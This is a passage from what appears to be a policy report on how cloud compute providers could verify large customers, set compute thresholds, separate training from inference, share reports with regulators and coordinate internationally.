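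The second tier makes structuring much more difficult. A customer needs about 32,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It could stay out of the top tier by dividing them among three unconnected identities, if each also stayed below the yearly total. To also stay out of the second tier, it would need at least 43 identities and would have to train one model across as many separate rentals. Most customers would find it easier to lie on the form. Splitting the work over time is easier than splitting it across identities, since a developer can save a half-trained model and continue elsewhere, but each large cluster it rents would still set off the capacity trigger.

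**Better algorithms.** Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would then take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026, which a customer with 1,000 H100s could do in a year. Egan and Heim would lower the threshold if falling compute needs brought dangerous models below it. They would raise it if regulation or society's defenses made those models less risky.

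These adjustments conflict if there is only one threshold, because it would have to rise to keep pace with the frontier but usually fall to keep covering a particular danger. With separate tiers, the top threshold can rise as frontier developers use more compute, while the second stays the same or falls. The customer with 1,000 H100s would then still have to name its parent company and state its purpose.

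Avellar and Grunewald suggest reassessing a threshold periodically or tying it to a known quantity, such as the amount of compute produced each year. An automatic link would save a regulator from debating the threshold every year, but it could defeat the purpose of the top tier. If the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had tripled every year since October 2023, roughly the rate at which the world's compute grew in 2026, it would have reached 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. A customer would need to run about 214,000 H100s for a year to pass it. Anthropic and OpenAI would still qualify for the top tier, but Reflection AI would not, and a government has the most to learn about unfamiliar companies.

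A yearly review is therefore better than an automatic link. The law could let an agency change the compute threshold within a set range, and require it to publish how many customers are in each tier and why it made the change. Providers would also need notice, since their contracts often run for several years.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Critics of compute thresholds also make a more basic objection, that the amount of compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that compute thresholds are likely to fail. Egan and Heim accept part of this argument, citing a drug-discovery model that raised concerns about chemical weapons without needing massive compute. Avellar and Grunewald likewise note that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of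 mass destruction, may not require an exceptional amount.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have strengthened the criticism. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the point in 2025 with OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a better example because the company published figures for its training compute. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built it on V3, which had taken about 2.8 million hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That is 4 percent of the 69 million hours calculated above. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 took far fewer hours than training V3 did.

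A provider that follows only frontier-scale training would have missed a customer doing this on rented chips. The three-tier scheme does somewhat better, since DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s are rated at about 32 million TPP in total, which would put a customer renting them well inside the second tier. But a provider using the scheme would learn little about a customer who starts with a finished model. Northwestern Polytechnical University rented 16 H200s this year partly for reinforcement learning, a method used to train reasoning models, and those chips reach only about 2 percent of the threshold for the second tier. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which is another reason to monitor inference as well as training.

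Supporters of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. Heim and colleagues argue that new capabilities and their risks are likely to appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. The provider can also often work out the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The EU's AI Act uses its threshold roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate smaller models.

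The defense is more convincing for customer verification than for rules on developers. If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless company, verification only requires the company to fill in a form and wait for the provider to check it, while a law using the same threshold could make it pay for months of safety testing. Wrongly leaving a company out is equally bad in both cases, and reasoning models have made this mistake more likely.

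Heim and colleagues would add other signs of risk, such as the type of training data, the model's design and the training method. The 2023 executive order did this for biology by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At the prices used here, a run of that size takes about 69,000 chip-hours and costs around $208,000. Many ordinary customers spend that much, and a provider can't see what data they are using, so the developer has to be the one responsible for reporting at that level.

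## Extending verification to fine-tuning and to running models

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, although they thought oversight of running models might become useful later. This was sensible in 2023, because most of a model's abilities came from one expensive training run and each answer afterwards cost very little.

The line between training and inference has since become less clear. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many sample answers and the developer adjusts it toward the ones that succeed. Producing these samples is inference, though its purpose is training. Sampling took 49 to 58 percent of the time in tests described in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), and 84 to 91 percent in those described in *History Rhymes* (2025). When the models could write longer answers,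 the share rose above 95 percent.

Models also do better when they compute for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough extra compute when it runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, however, that many such techniques plateau, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times more inference. Companies also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a cluster used for inference can now do the work of a large staff.

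Many customers don't need to train anything, because they can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. A check on training can't detect a customer who downloads and runs such a model.

Fine-tuning and inference need separate treatment, because a threshold based on volume misses nearly all fine-tuning, while for inference it catches mostly ordinary businesses.

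### Why a volume threshold misses fine-tuning

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data. Two are for the forward pass, in which the model computes an answer, and four are for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

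A customer who downloads this model and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/15,600 of the compute used to pretrain it. At 40 percent utilization, that takes roughly 1,700 H100-hours and costs about $5,000. The job would take 13 hours on 128 chips, and the customer would stay in the lowest tier of scrutiny. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the customer would have to fine-tune the model on 41 trillion tokens.

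Small jobs like this matter because they can undo a developer's safety work. Ansari cites research in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safeguards, and rates output filters as inadequate against a moderately skilled person who can retrain the model. But lowering the threshold far enough to cover such jobs would mean verifying every customer that spends $5,000 on chips, and the provider still couldn't tell which of them were removing safeguards.

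Reinforcement learning can use far more compute. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them through later training.

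A threshold in chip-hours works fairly well for jobs of this size, because billed hours include the time spent producing samples. It also catches these jobs early, because chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that they reach 5 to 20 percent of peak, against 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At 10 percent, a customer that uses 70 million H100-hours has performed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the nominal threshold.

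However, a customer's compute bill doesn't include pretraining that somebody else paid for. A customer that starts from a downloaded model can end up with a frontier model after renting a fraction of the compute that went into it. The provider should ask customers in the second tier and above which model they are starting from. It usually can't check the answer, but a regulator can learn far more from it than from the chip-hours alone, and a lie would be on record.

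### How many customers inference would add

A provider can't overlook a customer running a model on 16,000 H100s, but that customer is probably just selling a service. When a customer's inference keeps growing, the usual reason is that its product is selling. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that training consumes capital while inference brings in revenue, so the largest cloud companies plan for inference to eventually use at least as much energy as training.

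The size of a deployment gives some indication of what it could do. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion operations to produce one. At 10 percent utilization, one H100 produces roughly 500 tokens per second. If an agent works at 50 tokens per second, 16,000 chips can run 160,000 agents at once, while a single server with eight chips can run 80. The provider's bill would be the same whether the agents were answering customer complaints or attacking computer networks.

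Excluding inference also takes more work than including it. The bill covers every chip-hour, so a customer that only runs models on a large cluster will reach the top tier unless the provider exempts it. The November 2026 export rule has no such exemption.

How many customers inference would add depends on how the rented compute is distributed, which nobody has published. A rough estimate is still possible. The five leading developers had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute is outside the frontier labs. Much of the rest belongs to companies that use it themselves. Suppose that 2 million H100-equivalents were rented to everyone else, mostly for inference, and that this tripled during 2026. Suppose also that the number of customers above a given size falls in proportion to that size, a pattern that economists often find among companies.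 If customers range from 8 to 200,000 chips, the number renting more than *x* chips is about

6,000,000 ÷ (10.1 × *x*),

where 10.1 is the natural logarithm of 200,000 ÷ 8.

| Threshold, in H100s | Monthly rent at $3 per chip-hour | Estimated customers above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | $35 million | 40 |
| 5,000 | $11 million | 120 |
| 760 | $1.7 million | 780 |
| 100 | $219,000 | 5,900 |

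These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, since both the total and the pattern are assumptions. The relation between the rows is more useful: each halving of the threshold roughly doubles the number of customers above it. Counting inference in the top tier might add a few dozen companies worldwide, which is manageable. A full check on everyone running models on 760 chips would cover hundreds of companies, nearly all of them harmless.

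### Telling training from inference

An exemption for inference would be safe only if providers could reliably distinguish it from training. Large training runs have a recognizable rhythm, in which thousands of chips compute together and then slow down to exchange results, about once per second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep chips at or near full power for days or months, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with demand.

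Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much a provider can infer from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier on them. Without access to any code or data, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labeled about 3 percent of the other work as training. These findings are better evidence than those Heim and colleagues reviewed in 2024, for classifiers with 95 percent accuracy, because they cover newer chips and attempts to disguise training. But the largest machines in the test had eight chips, so the classifier's accuracy on a cluster of thousands is unknown.

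A provider can trust these readings as long as its customer doesn't control the software that reports them. A regulator that distrusts the provider needs its own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power cable of a single H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model, was the hardest kind of training to recognize.

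A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculate that a meter taking two readings per second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised large training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. However, they used simulated power data, and other equipment with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm. In all three studies, disguising the work lowered accuracy. Disguise tends to slow training or require more compute, which most discourages developers from disguising expensive frontier runs.

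Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when few customers are training models. Suppose a provider monitors 800 large customers, of whom 20 are training big models and 780 are only running them. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag all 20 customers who are training but also about 24 who are not, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. Watching each customer for longer would remove some of these errors, but not those from services that always look like training.

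Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. For most of each training step, the chips run the same kind of software as a service answering users, and they update the model in between. A provider that takes one short reading could mistake the training for inference. To tell them apart, it would need to watch for hours and look for recurring updates. Ansari warned in April that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

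The way a cluster's chips are networked is also a weaker clue than it was to whether a customer is training a model or running one. In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested checking the network because large training runs need fast connections. Running the largest models has often needed them too, so a fast network doesn't rule out inference. Frontier training is still unlikely on a slow network.

Classification is therefore good enough to justify questioning a customer whose use doesn't match its declared purpose, but not to justify automatically reporting a customer to the government or exempting one from an identity check.

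### Which measures are feasible now

*Beyond Training*, from September 2026, covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. Ansari rates 15 of them as deployable, meaning that at least one major company already has the technology in commercial use. A deployable measure may still fail against someone trying to get around it. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed with Ansari on five, so the ratings are reasonable but subjective.

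Most of the deployable measures belong to model services such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that rents out chips can carry out only some of them, and often in a cruder form:

| Measure | Ansari's rating | What a compute provider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account identity | Deployable | Verify the company renting the chips, but not its users |
| Usage metering | Deployable | Count chip-hours, but not tokens |
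| Access control | Deployable | Refuse or close an account |
| Rate limits | Deployable | Cap the number of chips |
| Output filtering | Deployable | Nothing, because it doesn't see the output |
| Sorting requests by the kind of work | Near-term | Nothing, because it doesn't see inside the model |
| Proof that a request ran on a stated model in secure hardware | Near-term | Supply the hardware, if the customer cooperates |
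| Energy use per request | Speculative | Measure the power of a whole cluster |

Ansari also rated each measure against different adversaries. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. If the state-level adversary is the one running the model, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate, mainly because the measures rely on the operator's cooperation. A separate compute provider can partly make up for this, since it can count the chips the operator uses or shut them off without the operator's help. It can't do so if the state owns the chips or controls the provider.

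Ansari observes that nobody has worked out how customer checks would operate for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. This gap mostly affects model services. A company that rents 5,000 chips to run a model signs much the same contract as a company that rents them for training, so the compute provider can verify both companies in the same way.

### The arguments for and against extension

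The main argument for covering inference is that most of the harm governments fear happens when a model runs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which at $3 per chip-hour would rent a server with eight H100s for less than two days. An attacker who did this would not have trained a model, so a scheme that covered only training would have no record of the work.

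The same example is also evidence against a volume threshold for inference, because any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would miss a customer spending $1,000. The basic identity check on every account could help investigators trace the attacker afterwards, if the attacker rented chips under a real name. Someone running the model on their own computer would leave no record with any provider.

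Very large deployments could become more worrying. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to argue that 100 times more inference compute typically improves performance as much as 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. If so, much of developers' further progress will come from using more compute on each task, and the most capable uses will be easier for a provider to see. But the link between capability and compute would weaken if anyone found a way to run a model with less compute.

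A broad extension would require more analysts and raise privacy concerns. If each full file took one analyst two weeks, 40 files would occupy fewer than two analysts for a year, while 780 would occupy about 30. Privacy is a greater concern for inference clusters than for training clusters because they handle the conversations of perhaps millions of people, rather than mostly one company's work. Counting chips reveals nothing about those conversations, but a regulator trying to judge whether a deployment was dangerous would soon want to know what users were asking. Baker and colleagues limit this problem by proposing to verify deployments only when they use thousands of chips for months.

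### Choosing among four options

| Option | What the compute provider does | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate capacity threshold for inference | Opens a file on every customer running models on more than a set number of chips | Harmful use on a few servers |
| Risk signals instead of volume | Investigates customers with suspicious owners, payments, traffic or complaints | Dangerous use by a customer that looks normal |
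| Duties on whoever hosts a model | Asks whether outsiders can use the model, and whether the host checks them | Private use, and hosts that lie |
| Checks at the model service only | Nothing | Downloaded and stolen models that people run themselves |

A separate threshold for inference has a practical flaw, because a customer can rent 20,000 chips for inference and switch them to training the same night without placing a new order. If the threshold were higher than the one for training, developers would have a reason to declare all their work as inference, and the provider would depend on an imperfect classifier to catch them. A lower threshold would lead the provider to investigate mostly online shops and software companies.

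Risk signals are better matched to the danger. Heim and colleagues suggest several for deployed models, including whether the model can use the internet or control machines, and how far it can act without supervision. But these are facts about the customer's software, which the provider doesn't see. The provider can still notice complaints from attack victims, unusual outgoing traffic or a payment from an unexpected source. These signals are useful for following up on customers of any size, though many will appear only after the harm has begun.

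Putting duties on hosts makes sense when outsiders use the model, because the host knows its users and can see their requests. The compute provider's role is to identify the hosts. Some will be small companies offering an open-weight model, and a regulator focused on OpenAI and Google might never notice them. Heim and colleagues suggest that where the law requires approval before a developer releases a model, the provider could also ask the host for proof of that approval.

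The best arrangement is a single set of tiers that counts all compute, including inference. From the second tier up, the provider would ask which model the customer trains or runs and whether outsiders can use it. In the top tier, a company that only runs models would go through the same identity check as a developer, because it could switch its chips to training. After that, it would need less follow-up unless its pattern of use changed. Model services would remain responsible for checking individual users.

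*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that adding inference to a threshold "would face serious problems", because compute thresholds are meant to separate AI systems that could be dangerous from those that can't be. The same model can run on eight chips or 80,000, so the amount of inference is a poor way to classify it. This is a stronger objection to rules on models than to customer verification, which only has to identify who controls a large amount of compute, whichever models they run on it.

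## Dividing the work between compute providers and government

The cloud company that received the order from Ferncliff, the hypothetical robot maker, knows about the 20,000 H100s but can't compel a Cayman fund to say who controls it. A government can ask the Cayman authorities or its own intelligence services, but it doesn't know about the order. Whoever designs the verification scheme therefore has to decide what the provider tells the government, and when.

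Many governments already rely on companies in this way. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. The table gives a suggested division of tasks for a compute scheme.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set thresholds and risk profiles | Government | Providers gain from a threshold that spares their customers |
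| Collect identity and ownership details | Provider | It is already negotiating with the customer |
| Verify them | Provider for documents and registries, government for hidden links | Officials have intelligence and can ask other governments |
| Keep records | Provider | It needs most of them for billing anyway |
| Spot exceptions | Both | The provider sees odd usage, and officials know which names matter |
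| Pool data across providers | Regulator or clearing house | Competitors shouldn't see one another's customer lists |
| Investigate | Government | It can demand documents and testimony |
| Refuse service | Provider, on its own decision or on an official order | It controls the chips |

Officials may be most tempted to hand over the task of setting thresholds, because providers know far more about chips. Egan and Heim want industry to help design the scheme, but they warn of regulatory capture. They suggest that the government bring in AI researchers and seek help from places with experience of regulating AI, such as the EU.

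### Four ways to share the files

Under an **inspection** model, the provider keeps every file, and officials read one only during an inspection or investigation. This works well for tracing incidents and gives the government the least data. But nobody in government would learn about the gap in Ferncliff's ownership record unless an inspector happened to pull that file, which might not happen until the 180 days were over.

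Under **profile reporting**, the provider reports only customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim chose this model. Ferncliff would match if the provider judged its source of funding unclear, but the provider has a genuine loan agreement on file and a $259 million contract to lose. The model also fits poorly with Egan and Heim's aim of pointing officials to the companies working at the cutting edge. If a newcomer with no problems in its paperwork ordered as much compute as the leading developers, but no more, it might match nothing in the profile.

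Publishing the profiles would also show evaders what to avoid, but providers can't apply profiles that the government keeps secret. American airlines had a similar problem when they checked terrorist watch lists themselves. Since 2010 they have sent passengers' names and birth dates to the Transportation Security Administration, which does the matching and tells the airline whether to issue a boarding pass. A compute provider could submit the names in a customer's file in the same way, without seeing the list.

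Under **threshold reporting**, the provider reports every customer above the compute threshold, suspicious or not. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires chip factories to file similar reports each quarter, with customer verification details on certain chip designers. Officials would receive Ferncliff's file before the provider handed over the chips, and they could compare the Cayman fund's name with what they know. The provider would not have to accuse its customer of anything. The drawback is that the government would hold files on companies that have done nothing wrong.

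In fiscal 2023, US banks and other financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions, according to FinCEN. A register of frontier-scale compute customers might have only a few dozen entries, so officials could read them all.

Under **licensing**, the government, or a body it authorizes, vets the customer, and the provider only has to check that the license is valid. In one version of this, BIS approves overseas data centers in advance to receive chips, and the data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China divides the checks between BIS, which licenses the sale, and the recipient, which screens remote users. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would apply export controls to cloud access. Mondaq's *House Passes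 Remote Access Security Act* notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems on the assumption, held for nearly twenty years, that these controls don't cover cloud access.

Officials with legal powers would have the best chance of finding out who controls Ferncliff. But if they failed to find out, every provider would accept the same license. With separate checks, a second provider might notice what the first overlooked. Licensing also makes lawful customers wait for an agency's decision. A private licensing body might be faster, but it would have no more access to intelligence than the provider.

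### When no provider sees the total

Suppose a customer rents 10,700 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, each provider would count about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All three would put the customer in the second of the tiers proposed earlier, and none would report it, even though the customer's total is 10²⁶ FLOP. The customer could run separate experiments on the three clusters, or use them one after another to train a single model.

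The same gap arises when honest customers use several providers. Anthropic rents from at least five, and none of them could tell a regulator how much compute Anthropic uses in total.

The November 2026 export rule does not stop a customer from exceeding its limit by splitting rentals among providers because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it adds up compute only across linked data centers. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Every operator would be under the limit, but the company would have more than nine times the limit in total.

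The simplest remedy is for providers to send the regulator a short entry for each customer in the second tier, listing its name, ultimate parent, chip-hours and largest number of chips held at once. They would send full files only for the top tier. The regulator could then add up the entries without any provider learning about a competitor's business. By the earlier estimate, about 780 customers running models worldwide would be in or above the second tier, which is a manageable number.

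If lawmakers don't want the government to hold that list, an independent clearing house could add up each customer's total and alert the regulator only when it crosses the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald think that limits on how much compute a provider may supply would probably need some kind of information-sharing platform. Their model is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering with one another. Institutions that notify FinCEN and follow its conditions get protection from lawsuits over the sharing.

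### Matching customers without showing the lists

Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a method for finding the names that two lists have in common without revealing the others. In one common version, Amazon would convert each customer's registration number *x* into a scrambled number H(*x*) and raise it to a secret power *a*. Google would do the same with its own secret power *b*. They would exchange the results, and each would raise the other's numbers to its own power. A customer on both lists produces the same final number, because

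(H(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ.

The companies do this in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work out the secret exponents, so the other customers' entries look like random numbers. Comparing the lists of the seven main suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic pair by pair would take 21 such exchanges, which is trivial for a computer.

The method finds matches, but adding up chip-hours takes a more elaborate version. Two shell companies with the same owner have different registration numbers, so providers would also have to compare owners and parent companies, and they can compare only the owners they have found. A match is also commercially sensitive, because Amazon would learn that its customer also buys from Google. A dishonest provider could add the names of companies it doesn't serve to find out which of them rent from a rival. An independent clearing house that returns only totals above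 the threshold avoids most of these problems, provided that everyone trusts it with the data.

### Antitrust

Companies that tell each other what their customers buy and how much may be breaking competition law. Egan and Heim found some encouragement in a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a list of large customers and their orders would tell competitors much more about a company's sales than a warning about a hacker's methods would. Competition authorities were already looking at partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

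Egan and Heim recommend that the Commerce Department work with both agencies to publish guidance, and they mention statutory protection as an alternative. Useful guidance would specify which fields providers may submit, exclude prices and contract terms, and require that the data go to a third party. Providers legally required to report directly to a regulator have much less to worry about, which is another reason to have the regulator add up the data.

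### The Cloud Security Act

American law also restricts what a provider may tell the government. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from voluntarily giving officials a customer's content or records. Exceptions include when the customer consents or when officials use legal process such as a warrant. A provider that suspects a customer of working for a foreign military may therefore hesitate to report it.

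On June 30, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to remove this obstacle, and the bill went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026). According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if the present Congress doesn't pass it.

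Gottheimer had considered a much stronger version. A draft dated January 11, U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have had the Commerce Department require American providers to verify all their foreign customers and pass the results to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency whenever a customer had ties to certain foreign entities. Commerce would have had 180 days to write the regulations. In the June press release, Moolenaar says the bill "will require" providers to verify their users' identities, which still sounds like the January version. The voluntary reporting described in the same release would not require this verification.

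The weakness of voluntary reporting is that providers can choose to report the customers they would least mind losing. It also depends on providers knowing who their customers are, and the bill's sponsors dropped the requirement to find out. The legal exception is still worth having because an agency can't override a statute by regulation, so a reporting duty based only on an agency rule could be blocked by the same statute. Until Congress acts, providers could include consent to disclosure in their contracts for large clusters.

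### What the work would cost the government

The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap between the agency's duties and its resources, partly because its technology is outdated. BIS also polices exports of many goods other than chips, so only part of the money could go to compute.

In finance, private companies bear nearly all the cost. Egan and Heim cite $229 million for FinCEN in the 2024 federal budget, including funding for 350 staff, and an estimated $40.7 billion that US financial institutions spent on financial crime compliance in 2022. That is about $178 for every dollar in FinCEN's budget. Both figures are old, and the ratio overstates the difference. The $229 million was the president's request, $39 million above the previous year's level, and it excludes the agencies that examine banks. The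 private estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products.

The ratio is also a poor guide to compute, because banks have to check vast numbers of accounts. If a provider spent $250,000 a year checking each of 40 top-tier customers, the total would be $10 million, less than 4 percent of Ferncliff's single order.

The government's workload depends mainly on the reporting model and the threshold. The next table assumes that an analyst needs two weeks to review a file and 12 weeks to investigate a suspicious customer or vet a license applicant. It also assumes that inspectors sample one file in ten and that one customer in ten looks suspicious. It uses the earlier estimates of customer numbers for the top tier and for everyone above 760 H100s.

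| Model | Analysts for 40 customers | Analysts for 780 customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Fewer than 1 | 3 |
| Profile reporting | 1 | 19 |
| Threshold reporting | 3 | 50 |
| Licensing | 10 | 187 |

FinCEN's budget is about $650,000 per employee, including computer systems and other overhead. At that rate, threshold reporting for the top tier would cost about $2 million a year, while licensing all 780 customers would cost $122 million, more than a quarter of BIS's entire budget request. These assumptions are rough, but a government could clearly afford to read a report on every frontier-scale customer, although finding people who understand the reports may be harder than funding their salaries.

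Egan and Heim would put these people in a new AI unit at the Commerce Department, which would draw on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A separate unit makes sense if the register includes domestic developers, since BIS exists to control exports. The unit would also need authority over the threshold. BIS lacked that kind of authority over its remote-access rule, which other parts of the government wrote.

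### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald would use private auditors to stretch BIS's budget, once the agency has a system for accrediting them. To audit customer checks, an auditor would review how the company screened its customers. The company would upload a standard report to an online platform, which would compare it with export licenses and shipping records and flag any customer above the threshold who has no report. BIS staff would then read the high-risk cases.

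A compute provisioning audit checks quantities instead of identities:

1. The provider compiles its records of which customer had which chips, along with bills and any measurements of utilization or power.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP from those records.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the sum against the hours it billed.
4. It reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

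A dishonest provider could leave a customer out of both the job records and the bills, so an auditor should also compare the total chip-hours recorded with the chip-hours that the chips in the building could supply. A site with 50,000 H100s has about 218 million chip-hours available in 182 days. If customers' jobs account for 190 million and repairs and idle time for 8 million, the provider has to explain the other 20 million, which would be enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

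Twice-yearly reports are too slow to stop a training run, because a developer can start and finish a 90-day run between two reports. They are better suited to checking what providers and developers have already told the regulator.

Auditors can also look in the wrong place. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. A compute regulator could similarly start from chip sales and investigate who runs any chips missing from providers' reports. There are no export filings for chips inside the United States, so the regulator would need sales records from companies such as Nvidia.

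Another difficulty is that an auditor chosen and paid by the provider has a reason to please it. The regulator could instead assign auditors itself and charge providers a fee to cover the cost.

### Providers and customers in different countries

When an American developer rents chips in the United Arab Emirates from G42, an Emirati company, at least two governments have a claim to the provider's report on that customer. The government of the country where the chips are should receive it first, because it can send inspectors and order a shutdown. The US government could ask for a copy as a condition of selling the chips, but other governments may object to their companies' records going to the United States. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to win foreign customers, including public agencies.

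Egan and Heim propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989. The FATF has 40 recommendations, including standards for customer verification, which members put into their own laws. It also lists countries with weak safeguards and calls on members to check customers from those countries more closely. A separate network, the Egmont Group, connects 166 national financial intelligence units so they can exchange information about cases. A compute scheme would need both functions, because common rules don't help much if a provider in Malaysia and one in Texas can't find out that they serve the same customer.

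The compute body could be much smaller. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and note that only a minority of these held AI chips. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, a 10-megawatt site could run about 9,200 H100s, roughly the number needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A standard adopted by the countries that host such sites would cover nearly all the relevant providers.

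Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy and threaten to withhold chips only if that failed. American policy now relies on threats, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it could downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. Threats may win cooperation from governments that need the chips, but Singapore has said it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore might find a shared rule on identifying large customers easier to accept, since such a rule needn't name China as the target.

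China belongs to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). A similar body for compute that included China could agree on how to verify a company and what records to keep, but probably not on which customers to refuse. The standard should therefore cover identity and record keeping, and leave blacklists to each government. A group without China could share more intelligence, but it would have no access to records from Chinese cloud providers.

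### Matching the division to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable division of work |
| --- | --- |
| Listing frontier developers | Threshold reporting every quarter, with totals pooled across providers |
| Warning of sudden advances | Threshold reporting before the provider hands over the chips |
| Supporting developers' legal duties | Providers report usage, auditors check it, and the regulator compares it with developers' filings |
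| Enforcing export controls | Providers trace parents and subtenants, and the government licenses customers from listed countries |
| Cutting off access | The government gives a formal order, and the provider carries it out |
| Tracing incidents | Providers keep records, and investigators obtain them through legal process |
| Verifying an international agreement | Inspectors whom both sides accept, with providers' reports as a cross-check |

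A government with several of these purposes can divide the work differently for each customer tier. Providers would keep small accounts only in their own records, include second-tier customers in the pooled totals, and send top-tier customers' files to the regulator before supplying any chips. Only customers linked to listed countries would need a license. Profile reporting is still a useful addition, because a provider that notices something alarming about an account of any size should be free to tell the government. The Cloud Security Act would allow this when the customer has ties to a US adversary.

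## Making providers answerable when they fail to check

If the cloud company serving Ferncliff, the invented robot maker, had never asked who controlled the Cayman fund, it would have collected $259 million in rent, and a Chinese developer would have its language model. Unless the law penalizes that failure to ask, the company has little reason to ask next time.

Gatekeeper liability penalizes a third party that could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a service. Kraakman (1986) worked out the theory in *Gatekeepers*, using examples such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Lichtman (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, mentions the more familiar case of a bar, which is sometimes liable when its bartenders serve someone who then drives drunk and hurts other people.

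### Kraakman's four conditions

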